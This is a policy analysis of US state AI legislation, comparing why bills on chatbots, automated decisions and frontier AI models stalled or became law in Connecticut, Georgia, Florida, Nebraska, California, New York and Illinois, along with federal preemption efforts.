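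Governors also protect their states' economies, which individual legislators may feel less responsible for. In its *Statement on Governor's Veto of SB 1047* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom, saying the bill would have stifled innovation and put the state's lead in AI at risk. This claim is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened under SB 1047.

Critics mostly object to how the bargaining works. Hochul, then a new governor, was already using chapter amendments to negotiate with progressives "behind closed doors, where she keeps most of the leverage," according to New York Focus' *Hochul's Chapter Amendments Could Undermine New Birth Center Law* (2022). Legislators had passed a bill to get around the health department's strict licensing rules for midwife-led birth centers, but Hochul insisted on leaving licensing with the department. Richard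 Gottfried, who chaired the Assembly's health committee, defended the result as better than no law.

The public learned what Hochul wanted to remove from the RAISE Act only because people who had seen her draft told reporters. Legislators voted on the amendment in public, but by then the terms were settled, and they had to either accept them or break a promise to the governor.

A veto is more open than this, and than most of the ways a bill can die in a legislature. Newsom and Youngkin both put their names to their decisions and published reasons that critics could dispute, while a committee chair who holds a bill does neither. Voters can also punish a governor for a veto if they hear about it before they vote. New York's legislators passed more AI bills in June 2026, including one that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report how AI affects their hiring. Hochul could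 ask legislators not to send her the bills until late in the year, and according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026), she might leave the controversial ones until after the November election.

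## What separates bills that became law from bills that stalled

The stalled bills described so far came from different states and covered different subjects, so it is hard to tell how much any one obstacle, such as a hostile speaker or a missed deadline, mattered. Comparing similar bills that had different outcomes makes this easier to judge. The closest match is in Connecticut, where one senator sponsored a broad AI bill in 2024, 2025 and 2026 under the same governor.

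### Connecticut's SB 2

James Maroney, a Democrat who co-chairs the legislature's General Law Committee, began with an easier subject. His 2023 bill required the state government to disclose its own use of AI. It "sailed through" both chambers, according to the nonprofit news site CT Mirror (2025), and Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, signed it.

Maroney's 2024 bill, SB 2, applied to private companies that built or used "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or largely control important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. These companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly's research office. Companies that used the systems would also have needed a risk management program.

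Connecticut's Senate passed the AI bill 24–12 on party lines, and Governor Lamont then told reporters he would veto it, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), a report by CBIA, the state's main business association. He thought the bill might stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier among the states, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2024). The House did not vote on it before the session ended on May 8.

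Maroney filed a new SB 2 in 2025 and cut it heavily to win Republican votes. The final Senate text no longer mentioned "algorithmic discrimination" and exempted health care. It also dropped many of the duties for companies that build or use AI, according to CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025). The Senate passed it 32–4 on May 14, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favor, CT Mirror reported. Gary Winfield, a Democrat, voted yes but said the bill now had "a glaring hole in it."

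The cuts did not satisfy Lamont. Hours before the vote, he had said he worried about a patchwork of state rules in which Connecticut's would be "probably stricter and broader than most." He threatened another veto, and the House again adjourned without voting.

Lamont did not veto SB 2 in 2024 or 2025, although accounts of the bill dwell on his veto threat, because neither version reached him. The 2025 bill's official history, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ends on May 16 with the bill on the House calendar. The 2024 bill also "died on the House calendar," according to the research office's summary. Both bills therefore stalled in the House, and a list of vetoes would omit them.

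House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat, was waiting for the sponsors to reach a deal with Gov. Lamont's administration. If they had one, he said in News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*, "We'd love to run the bill." Lamont's objection was the real obstacle, and Ritter spared him a veto by not calling the bill for a vote.

The legislature might have had the votes to override the governor. Connecticut requires two-thirds of each chamber, including 24 of 36 senators, and SB 2 got 24 Senate votes in 2024 and 32 in 2025. But Ritter would have had to allow an override vote, and Democrats in both chambers would have had to vote against their own governor.

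The Senate also did not vote on Lamont's own AI bill, SB 1249. The bill reached the Senate calendar on April 9, 2025, the same day as SB 2, and its history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists no later action. The governor and the Senate therefore each ended the year without their preferred bill, though some of Lamont's proposals may have passed in other legislation. The history contains no evidence that senators were retaliating.

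### What changed in Connecticut in 2026

Maroney's next bill, SB 5, passed the Senate on April 21, 2026, by 32–4, the same margin as in 2025. The House passed it 131–17 on May 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Lamont signed it at the end of the month. (National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) gives the date as May 27, while Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, give May 29.)

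Neither the calendar nor a change of membership can explain why the Connecticut House passed SB 5 but never voted on SB 2. SB 5 left the Senate 15 days before the end of its session, while SB 2 left three weeks before the 2025 session ended. Connecticut elects its House every two years, so the same members were there for both bills, apart from any vacancies.

Both the text and the governor's position changed between SB 2 and SB 5. The Senate titled SB 2 "An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence" and SB 5 "An Act Concerning Online Safety". SB 5 restricts companion chatbots for minors and lets parents sue over violations. Employers must disclose their use of AI in hiring and similar decisions. Marmor and colleagues note that employers don't have to assess the risks of that use, which the 2024 bill would have required of users of high-risk systems. The law doesn't mention algorithmic discrimination.

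A deal between Lamont and Maroney then persuaded House leaders to allow a vote, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. Lamont's office had already moved from talk of a veto to "qualified support" by late April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Connecticut SB 5 AI Regulation 2026* (2026), though a wiki is a weak source. CT Mirror also credits Attorney General William Tong, who backed many of the bill's ideas in the first days of the session.

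Maroney's 2025 bill was already much weaker than his 2024 one, and Governor Lamont still opposed it, so weakening the bill doesn't fully explain why he accepted SB 5. SB 5 was probably stricter than the 2025 version in some ways, since it let parents take chatbot companies to court. The biggest change was the bill's subject. Lamont had worried about being out of step with other states, and by the time the Senate passed SB 5, at least four states had enacted chatbot laws that year (Nebraska was the fourth, by Troutman Pepper Locke's count), so a chatbot law would no longer make Connecticut an outlier. This explanation is inferred from Lamont's earlier objections, and he did not give it himself.

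The two 32–4 votes are also some evidence against position-taking. When senators voted in May 2025, they knew the governor might stop the bill, as he had the year before. In April 2026 they had more reason to expect the bill to become law. If many of the 32 had privately opposed AI regulation in 2025, the 2026 vote should have been closer. The margin was the same, although the text was different and some members may have switched in each direction.

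SB 5 also shows that federal pressure did not stop AI bills everywhere in 2026. President Trump's executive order on state AI laws came after Connecticut's first bill and before SB 5, which passed. SB 5's child safety provisions may have looked safer from federal pressure, though the order's exemption for such provisions is narrow.

### Georgia's chatbot bill and Florida's

Georgia's SB 540 and Florida's SB 482 both addressed chatbots and minors, and Republicans held both chambers and the governorship in each state. Florida's Senate passed SB 482 on March 4, 2026, and Georgia's Senate passed SB 540 two days later. Georgia's House passed SB 540 on March 25, and the Senate accepted the House's changes on March 27, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Georgia AI Bills Governor April 2026* (2026). Florida's House speaker never allowed a vote on SB 482.

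Support was overwhelming in both Georgia and Florida's Senate. PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540* (2026) counts 264 votes for SB 540 and one against across all recorded roll calls. The one vote against came on the last roll call, when senators accepted the House version 44–1.

Georgia's bill also passed without becoming obviously milder. The text that first passed the Senate covered "conversational AI services" (Georgia General Assembly, *Senate Bill 540*, 2026). The Georgia General Assembly's final version covers only "AI companion chatbots", a narrower group, but it requires operators to verify users' ages in some circumstances, which the summary of the Senate's version does not mention. Like Florida's parental consent rule, age checks create work for companies. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) asked Governor Brian Kemp to veto the bill on April 2, six days after final passage.

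Kemp signed SB 540, the Georgia Senate Press Office announced on May 15 in *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540 to Protect Children* (2026). A governor's support was necessary in practice, but it was not enough. Florida's bill stalled despite Ron DeSantis's strong backing, while Georgia's became law even though CCIA evidently thought in April that Kemp might still reject it.

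Support from Senate leaders does not guarantee that a bill will pass, though a sponsor's position could help. SB 540's sponsor, Jason Anavitarte, was the Senate majority leader, while Tom Leek, who sponsored Florida's SB 482, was not one of his chamber's top leaders. A majority leader usually influences which House bills get a Senate vote, and House leaders want their own bills to pass. But SB 482 also had a powerful supporter, Florida's Senate president, who backed it openly. In Connecticut, the two top Senate leaders co-sponsored the 2025 version of SB 2 and held a press conference to promote it, but the bill still died.

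The remaining difference is how the second chamber's leaders handled the bills. Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to take up SB 482, while Georgia's House leaders let SB 540 through. The Georgia leaders' decision doesn't show what they thought of AI regulation, because they may have had doubts but decided that a dispute with the Senate's majority leader wasn't worth it.

### Nebraska's single chamber

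Nebraska has only one legislative chamber, so its experience might help show whether second chambers cause bills to stall. Its chatbot law began as Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185. A committee approved the bill 8–0 after a hearing on February 9, 2026, at which Google and two business groups testified in favor. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists no opponents.

Senators added the text of LB 1185 to LB 525, a farm data bill that the governor had asked Senator Jacobson to introduce more than a year earlier. The combined bill passed 49–0 on April 10, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act* (2026), and Governor Jim Pillen approved it four days later, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026). The legislature then postponed LB 1185 indefinitely without giving it a final vote of its own, according to FastDemocracy's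 *Adopt the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Like Hawaii's HB 1782, LB 1185 looks dead in a tracker although most of its policy is law.

Nebraska's LB 525 would probably have done well in a two-chamber legislature too, because Google wanted the chatbot provisions and the governor wanted the rest. Georgia, Iowa, Hawaii and Washington, which all have two chambers, also passed chatbot laws in 2026. Bills with real opponents are a better test of what a second chamber does, and on those Nebraska looks less unusual. Sponsors narrowed frontier AI bills in both Nebraska and Tennessee, which has two chambers, after hearing from the White House. An outside opponent can weaken a bill without a second chamber by persuading its sponsor.

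Nebraska also differs from other states in ways unrelated to its single chamber. Its legislators run without party labels, every substantive bill gets a hearing, and a minority can filibuster, since ending debate takes 33 of the 49 votes. If Nebraska passed more AI bills than its neighbors, any of these differences could be the reason, and no other state has a single-chamber legislature for comparison.

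Eliminating the second chamber could also have only a limited effect. Even if every bill that died in the second chamber in Brown and Garlick's data had become law, the share enacted would have risen only from 21 percent to 28 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because governors would veto some of those bills and members might reject more bills themselves if they knew that no other chamber would review their work.

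Nebraska's votes are easier to interpret because its legislature has a single chamber. A senator who votes yes on final passage can't rely on another chamber to stop the bill, and because the governor had requested this one, nobody could have counted on a veto. The 49–0 vote is therefore better evidence of sincere support than South Carolina's 44–0 vote for S. 788, which senators cast after the House's deadline.

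### California's SB 813, a bill that came back

A bill can stall in one year without failing. California's Senate Appropriations Committee held SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, on May 23, 2025, but the bill carried over to 2026, and McNerney used the time to rewrite it.

As first written, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. A certificate would have protected developers from most lawsuits over injuries, unless they had caused the harm intentionally. Senate staff called this "near total immunity", and trial lawyers and child advocates opposed it. Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, found its standards too vague.

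CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's texts, votes and analyses, shows how much McNerney gave up. He weakened the legal protection in spring 2025 and removed it in January 2026. A proposed state commission on AI standards replaced the attorney general in the bill, and by late August an existing agency had replaced the commission. The final law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets criteria for organizations that check AI systems but doesn't require developers to hire one. An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case.

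These changes shrank the opposition. The Senate's last analysis lists only the Business Software Alliance against the bill and Anthropic among its supporters. OpenAI also backed it, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AI companies had little to fear from the law because it is voluntary.

Even so, the bill needed help at the end from leaders, who can get a bill to the floor as well as keep it off. With a week left in the session, Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry moved to take it out of the Assembly's Rules Committee. Josh Hoover, a Republican, refused unanimous consent (CalMatters has the transcript), so the motion needed 41 votes, and it got 54. The Assembly passed the bill 67–6 on August 30, the Senate accepted the changes 37–0 the same day, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9.

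SB 813 paused in its first chamber, so strictly speaking it never stalled. AB 1405, on registering AI auditors, is a better example of a stall that turned out to be a delay. It had already passed the Assembly when the California Senate Appropriations Committee listed it in *Two Year Bills in Senate Appropriations Committee* among the bills left on the suspense file. Newsom signed both bills on the same day. A count of stalled bills at the end of 2025 would have wrongly included AB 1405.

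The Assembly Appropriations Committee held McNerney's SB 833, on AI in critical infrastructure, on the same day it released SB 813, even though SB 833 had passed the Senate unanimously. Legislative staff thought that either bill might cost tens of millions of dollars, so the estimates alone don't explain the choice. However, the committee amended SB 813 when releasing it and may have expected its cost to fall.

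The bills differed in who supported them. Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI, sponsored SB 813 and lobbied for it. McNerney's office also noted in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the governor's own expert panel had recommended independent assessments. SB 833 had few groups on record in favor, so a committee that had to cut something may have found it easier to hold than a bill with both opponents and strong supporters.

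### Eight bills compared

The table sets these bills side by side. The crossover date is the day the first chamber passed the bill.

| Bill | Subject | First vote | Crossover | Sponsor's rank | Governor's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | Automated decisions | 24–12 | April 2024 | Committee co-chair | Threatened a veto | No House vote |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | AI disclosures and job training | 32–4 | May 14, 2025 | Committee co-chair | Threatened a veto | No House vote |
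| Connecticut SB 5 | Chatbots, hiring | 32–4 | April 21, 2026 | Committee co-chair | Made a deal with the sponsor | Law |
| Georgia SB 540 | Chatbots and minors | Unanimous | March 6, 2026 | Majority leader | Signed despite a request for a veto | Law |
| Florida SB 482 | Chatbots and minors | 35–2 | March 4, 2026 | Not a top leader | Campaigned for it | No House vote |
| Nebraska LB 525 | Chatbots, farm data | 49–0 | None | Committee chair | Requested the original bill | Law |
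| California SB 813 | Voluntary AI checks | 31–7 | January 27, 2026 | Committee chair | His panel had recommended the idea | Law, after a year's delay |
| California SB 833 | AI in infrastructure | 37–0 | June 3, 2025 | Committee chair | Never had to decide | Held in committee |

The first vote did not reliably predict whether a bill became law. Of two bills with 32–4 votes, one became law and the other did not. The bill with the second-largest share of votes against it became law, while a unanimous one died. The sponsor's rank was little better as a predictor, since Maroney and McNerney each had one bill succeed and another fail while holding the same position. Georgia's majority leader may have had an advantage, but he is the only top leader in the table.

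The amount of time available mattered less than South Carolina's missed deadline might suggest. SB 833 failed despite having more than a year in its second chamber, while SB 5 needed ten days.

A bill's subject matters more. Three of the four laws deal with chatbots, compared with one of the four bills that failed. The laws' other provisions also tended to require less of companies. Connecticut requires disclosure in hiring instead of risk assessments, and California's AI checks are voluntary. California's AB 2930, like Connecticut's first SB 2, was a broad bill on automated decisions. It died in 2024 without a Senate floor vote.

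The clearest difference is whether someone with the power to stop the bill kept objecting to it. Lamont's objection stopped SB 2 twice, and the House voted once he had dropped it, while Perez never dropped his. This explanation risks being circular, because any bill that becomes law has by definition got past everyone who could have stopped it. Connecticut is more convincing evidence because Ritter stated his condition in 2025, a year before the deal was reached and the House voted.

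The eight bills are a very small, non-random sample. They were chosen because they were well documented or made a good contrast, and half are failed bills so that the two groups could be compared. The table can therefore prove little by itself. If a veto threat made no difference and four of the eight bills failed at random, both threatened bills would be among the failures about one time in five (4/8 × 3/7). Those two were also versions of one bill facing one governor, so they are closer to one case than two.

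## Where rules for the most capable AI models are decided

In this section, a rule counts as decided once its text or its fate is settled. That often happens before or after the final floor vote, when an ordinary bill should be decided. Florida's chatbot bill had almost no chance left when senators passed it a second time, and New York's governor was still rewriting the RAISE Act six months after legislators had voted for it.

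Floor votes decided little for most of the frontier AI bills described so far, such as SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and Utah's HB 286 never got one. Illinois's SB 315 suggests that floor votes can matter more. Both chambers passed it by wide margins in May 2026, and the governor signed it unchanged.

### How Illinois passed SB 315

When Senate President Don Harmon filed SB 315 in January 2025, it made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Illinois leaders keep *shell bills* like this one so that they can insert new text late in a session. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists an 11–0 committee vote for the shell in March 2025, followed by more than a year of inactivity from that April. Because the bill did not yet concern AI, the vote is no evidence of what senators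 thought about AI.

The AI rules came from other bills. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic senator, filed SB 3312 in February 2026 under the title SB 315 now has. In the House, Daniel Didech had already proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which called for outside audits of large developers and child protection plans for chatbots.

SB 3312 never left committee. Edly-Allen instead put frontier rules into SB 315, filing the first of four amendments on May 11. The Senate adopted all four and passed the bill 52–5 on May 21. The House passed it 110–0 on May 27, and Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 6. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that the earlier bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after most of its substance passed the Senate in SB 315. A tracker would count SB 3312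 as a failure, much like Hawaii's HB 1782.

The bill's text was settled in the ten days before the Senate vote. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that the amendments followed requests from the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors regulation. The amendments delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028, required large developers to register and pay fees, and clarified who could carry out an audit. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained on May 13 that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, but two weeks later he was one of the bill's chief co-sponsors.

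The House did not amend the bill, so its members could only accept or reject the Senate's text. One opponent, the internet trade group NetChoice, seems to have responded to an outdated version. *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), which NetChoice sent to a House committee on May 26, criticizes a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a vague definition of child safety risk, but neither was in the text the Senate had passed five days earlier.

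### The audit duty

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shares most of its definitions and duties with the California and New York laws, but adds a duty that neither has. Starting in 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

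The auditor checks whether the developer has done what the law requires, including following its own published safety plan, but does not decide whether a model is safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could follow its plan exactly and still release something dangerous (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

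OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. Trade groups opposed it, mostly because of the audits. NetChoice told the House committee that no "credible or standardized ecosystem" of auditors existed. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) repeated this complaint to the governor ten days later in almost the same words. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, worried about the cost, though the audit duty applies only to developers above the revenue threshold.

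The Act calls for audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards," and the groups are probably right that nobody has yet agreed on any for frontier AI. But few firms would prepare to offer a service that no law required. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay until 2028 leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

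### What the three laws require

California, New York and Illinois regulate models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The table shows where the laws differ. It draws on the Illinois text and two comparisons, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine and *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank.

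| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 if there is such a risk | 72 hours, or 24 if there is such a risk |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
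| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Local rules on frontier models | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |

California, New York and Illinois can set a standard for the country because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. A company that wants to sell in those three states has to meet their rules, and it usually sells the same model in Texas. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of the AI market. The laws also work partly by making companies publish safety plans, which people in any state can read online. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a note by another law firm,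 calls the result "essentially a national framework."

A company that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest rule on each point. It will therefore have to report incidents within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, and undergo the audits Illinois requires. One legislature can raise the standard for all such companies by adding a single duty. Jeremy Kudon, who heads the American Innovators Network, objected that the audits broke the principle of having three states follow the same framework in the first year of such laws.

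The standard covers few models, however. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed the 10^26 threshold as of May 2026. The penalties are also small. A repeat violation costs at most $3 million, which is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the laws treat as large.

Michigan and Massachusetts have also considered frontier bills, both of which were still at an early stage in CSIS's review, which runs through June 2026. Michigan's HB 4668 would require outside audits and would cover developers according to how much they spend on computing. Massachusetts's S. 2630 is closer to California's law and would leave audits optional. CSIS thinks Michigan's audit requirement may be dropped during negotiations, as a similar one was in California. Unless legislators pass them first, both bills will die around the turn of the year, when their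 two-year cycles end.

### Committees and chamber leaders

Illinois's leaders helped move SB 315 forward, which Florida's speaker refused to do for SB 482. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch became the bill's first House sponsor on the day it arrived from the Senate. The House extended a committee deadline for it and, on May 25, voted 66–29 to suspend a rule blocking it. Two days later, nobody voted against the bill itself. The 29 members who opposed the suspension may have objected to the hurry, or may have voted no because minority parties routinely do so on procedure.

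Other AI bills had even fewer opponents in the Senate. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) lists two that passed 57–0, one on ticket-buying bots and one on users at risk of suicide. Both were still waiting for the House when it passed SB 315, with only days left in the session. The number of senators in favor does not explain why leaders put SB 315 first.

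Leaders and committee chairs seem to have more power over whether a bill on the most capable AI models passes than over its content. In Illinois, the sponsor wrote the amendments after hearing from companies, officials and the other party. When leaders did shape a bill's text, as in Utah, they did so mainly by refusing to call it for a vote.

### Governors

Pritzker, unlike Newsom and Hochul, changed nothing after the legislature voted. He indicated on the evening of the House vote that he would sign. In a letter dated nine days later, CCIA asked him to veto the bill and have the state study whether qualified auditors exist, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing.

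Legislators probably had the votes to override a veto by Pritzker. An override in Illinois takes three-fifths of each chamber, or 71 representatives and 36 senators, and the bill had passed with 110 votes in the House and 52 in the Senate. Pritzker may also not have needed a veto to get changes, because his administration's emergency management agency had asked for amendments in May, before legislators voted on the bill.

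A governor's warning can decide a bill's fate even in a state like Colorado, where committees have to vote on every bill. The Colorado House passed two tax bills by wide margins in May 2026. About a week later, their sponsors asked a Senate committee to kill them because Governor Jared Polis had said he would not sign them without a cut in the income tax rate, according to The Sum & Substance's *2026 Colorado legislative analysis* (2026). The bills officially failed by committee vote, although Polis's warning had already decided the outcome.

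### Negotiation with the companies

CSIS compared six state bills with European rules and industry commitments and found that the most demanding proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law. California's 2024 proposal to require a way to shut models down, for example, does not appear in any of the later state bills. Anthropic made a similar point in support of SB 315, saying the bill turned practices that leading developers "already follow voluntarily" into a minimum for all of them.

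The companies were also trying to influence more than one state. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators that the federal government was best placed to regulate frontier safety, but that aligned laws in three states could help create "a de facto national direction of travel." A company that expects some regulation has good reason to support a bill it finds acceptable and then ask other states to copy it.

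Requirements for outside audits are the best available test of how much the companies decide. New York's sponsors dropped the requirement from the RAISE Act before it passed. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. The Illinois requirement survived opposition from at least four trade groups, so the industry does not have a veto as a single body. But Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill, so it is not an example of legislators overruling the developers it regulates. MultiState notes that a key voice in the debate, apparently OpenAI, suddenly changed its position and backed the bill.

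This evidence fits two explanations. Leading developers may hold an informal veto, so that a frontier bill passes only if they accept it. Or they may back bills that they expect to pass anyway, to get better terms. If a state enacted a frontier law even though all the largest developers opposed it, that would show they have no veto, but none of the three laws passed that way.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that SB 315 was a positive development, but he feared that such modest standards could become the long-term norm instead of a first step.

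### Congress

Congress can override all three laws. After senators rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the next serious attempt was much narrower. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have preempted only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Those could have included all three frontier laws, according to law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

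Industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed the draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), though for different reasons. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft's safety rules the best federal proposal so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good overall.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with four co-sponsors, two from each party. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish safety plans, register with a federal official and undergo an independent audit every year. State attorneys general who opted in would receive redacted audit reports. A statement of support on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, welcomed the bill's preemption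 as narrower than the June draft's.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Senators were negotiating a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on talks among the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would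 have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Democrats won that election and will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though it could bring a federal standard. Bills the current Congress has not passed will die when it ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

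Congress has not agreed on a federal law, so for now the decision stays with the states. In 2025 there were one or two state laws, none requiring audits, and by 2028 there will be three, one of them with audits. Members of Congress who favor regulation would therefore give up more by accepting preemption than they would have a year earlier, and they will probably ask for more in return. That may be one reason the FRONTIER Act includes yearly audits, although its sponsors might have wanted them anyway.

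Illinois legislators planned for a federal law. A developer can satisfy the Act by following a federal rule that the state's emergency management agency accepts as equivalent. California and New York have similar clauses, but Illinois also requires the federal rule to include audits at least as strict as its own.

Federal officials can also act without a vote in Congress, as they did in June 2026. An executive order set up a voluntary program for companies to give the government early access to their models, according to CSIS. That month, a federal directive blocked people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

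### Courts and changes after enactment

A court could strike down one of the three frontier laws, perhaps in a suit by the federal AI Litigation Task Force. It couldn't write a replacement, so the question would return to state legislators or Congress.

A law can also change after enactment without a court ruling, as Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions did. Companies objected to its disclosure and appeal requirements, and a lawsuit challenged it. Legislators tried to overhaul it in 2024 and 2025, but three bills negotiated in public died for lack of consensus. Governor Jared Polis then convened a working group whose members ranged from large technology companies to the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group. The group met privately for six months and agreed on a framework, which legislators passed in 2026 as SB 189, before the original law had taken effect.

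SB 189 still requires companies to tell people when AI makes an important decision about them and to let them appeal. The 2024 vote therefore settled that Colorado would have a law on the subject, but not what it would say. The lawsuit may have made compromise more attractive, though the new text came from the working group.

Illinois's audit duty could be weakened in the same way. It doesn't apply until 2028, so its opponents can use the 2027 session to ask for a delay or for the study that CCIA proposed. Legislators who gave the bill 110 votes in May 2026 would have to explain a reversal, but Colorado's sponsors faced the same problem. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored SB 189, was able to present its shorter list of duties as a new law to be proud of.

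### Why floor votes still matter

Legislators have written nearly all of the text that governors, leaders and companies bargain over when they negotiate rules for frontier models, so they do more than approve the result. California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, and Hochul's version of the RAISE Act copied SB 53. Edly-Allen and Didech then used both laws as models. Hochul could demand changes in December 2025 only because legislators had passed a bill in June that she did not want to sign as written or veto.

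Ideas that fail in one legislature come back in another. Sponsors in New York and California gave up on audit requirements in 2025, and Illinois enacted them a year later. Without the earlier bills, fewer people would have worked out what an audit requirement should say or known which companies would oppose it. Ideas also come back within the same state. SB 3312 died in committee, but most of its contents became law.

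Some lopsided votes settle a bill's fate, as the Illinois House's 110–0 vote on SB 315 did. Governor Pritzker had not publicly threatened to veto the bill, and five Republican senators had voted against it the week before, so opposition was possible. Some representatives may still have voted yes because their leaders in both parties were sponsors.

The 2025 Senate vote on the moratorium mattered even more, because the moratorium could have blocked all three frontier laws before they took effect. The 99–1 margin suggests that its supporters had given up before the roll call, so part of the decision came earlier, but they gave up because they could not win.

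Expected votes shape private bargaining in the same way. Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats in the Illinois Senate and could have passed SB 315 without Republican votes. Edly-Allen still amended the bill, partly at Republicans' request, and most Republicans voted for it. She evidently thought a large majority was worth some concessions, perhaps because a bill backed by both parties' leaders is harder to veto and harder to repeal before 2028.
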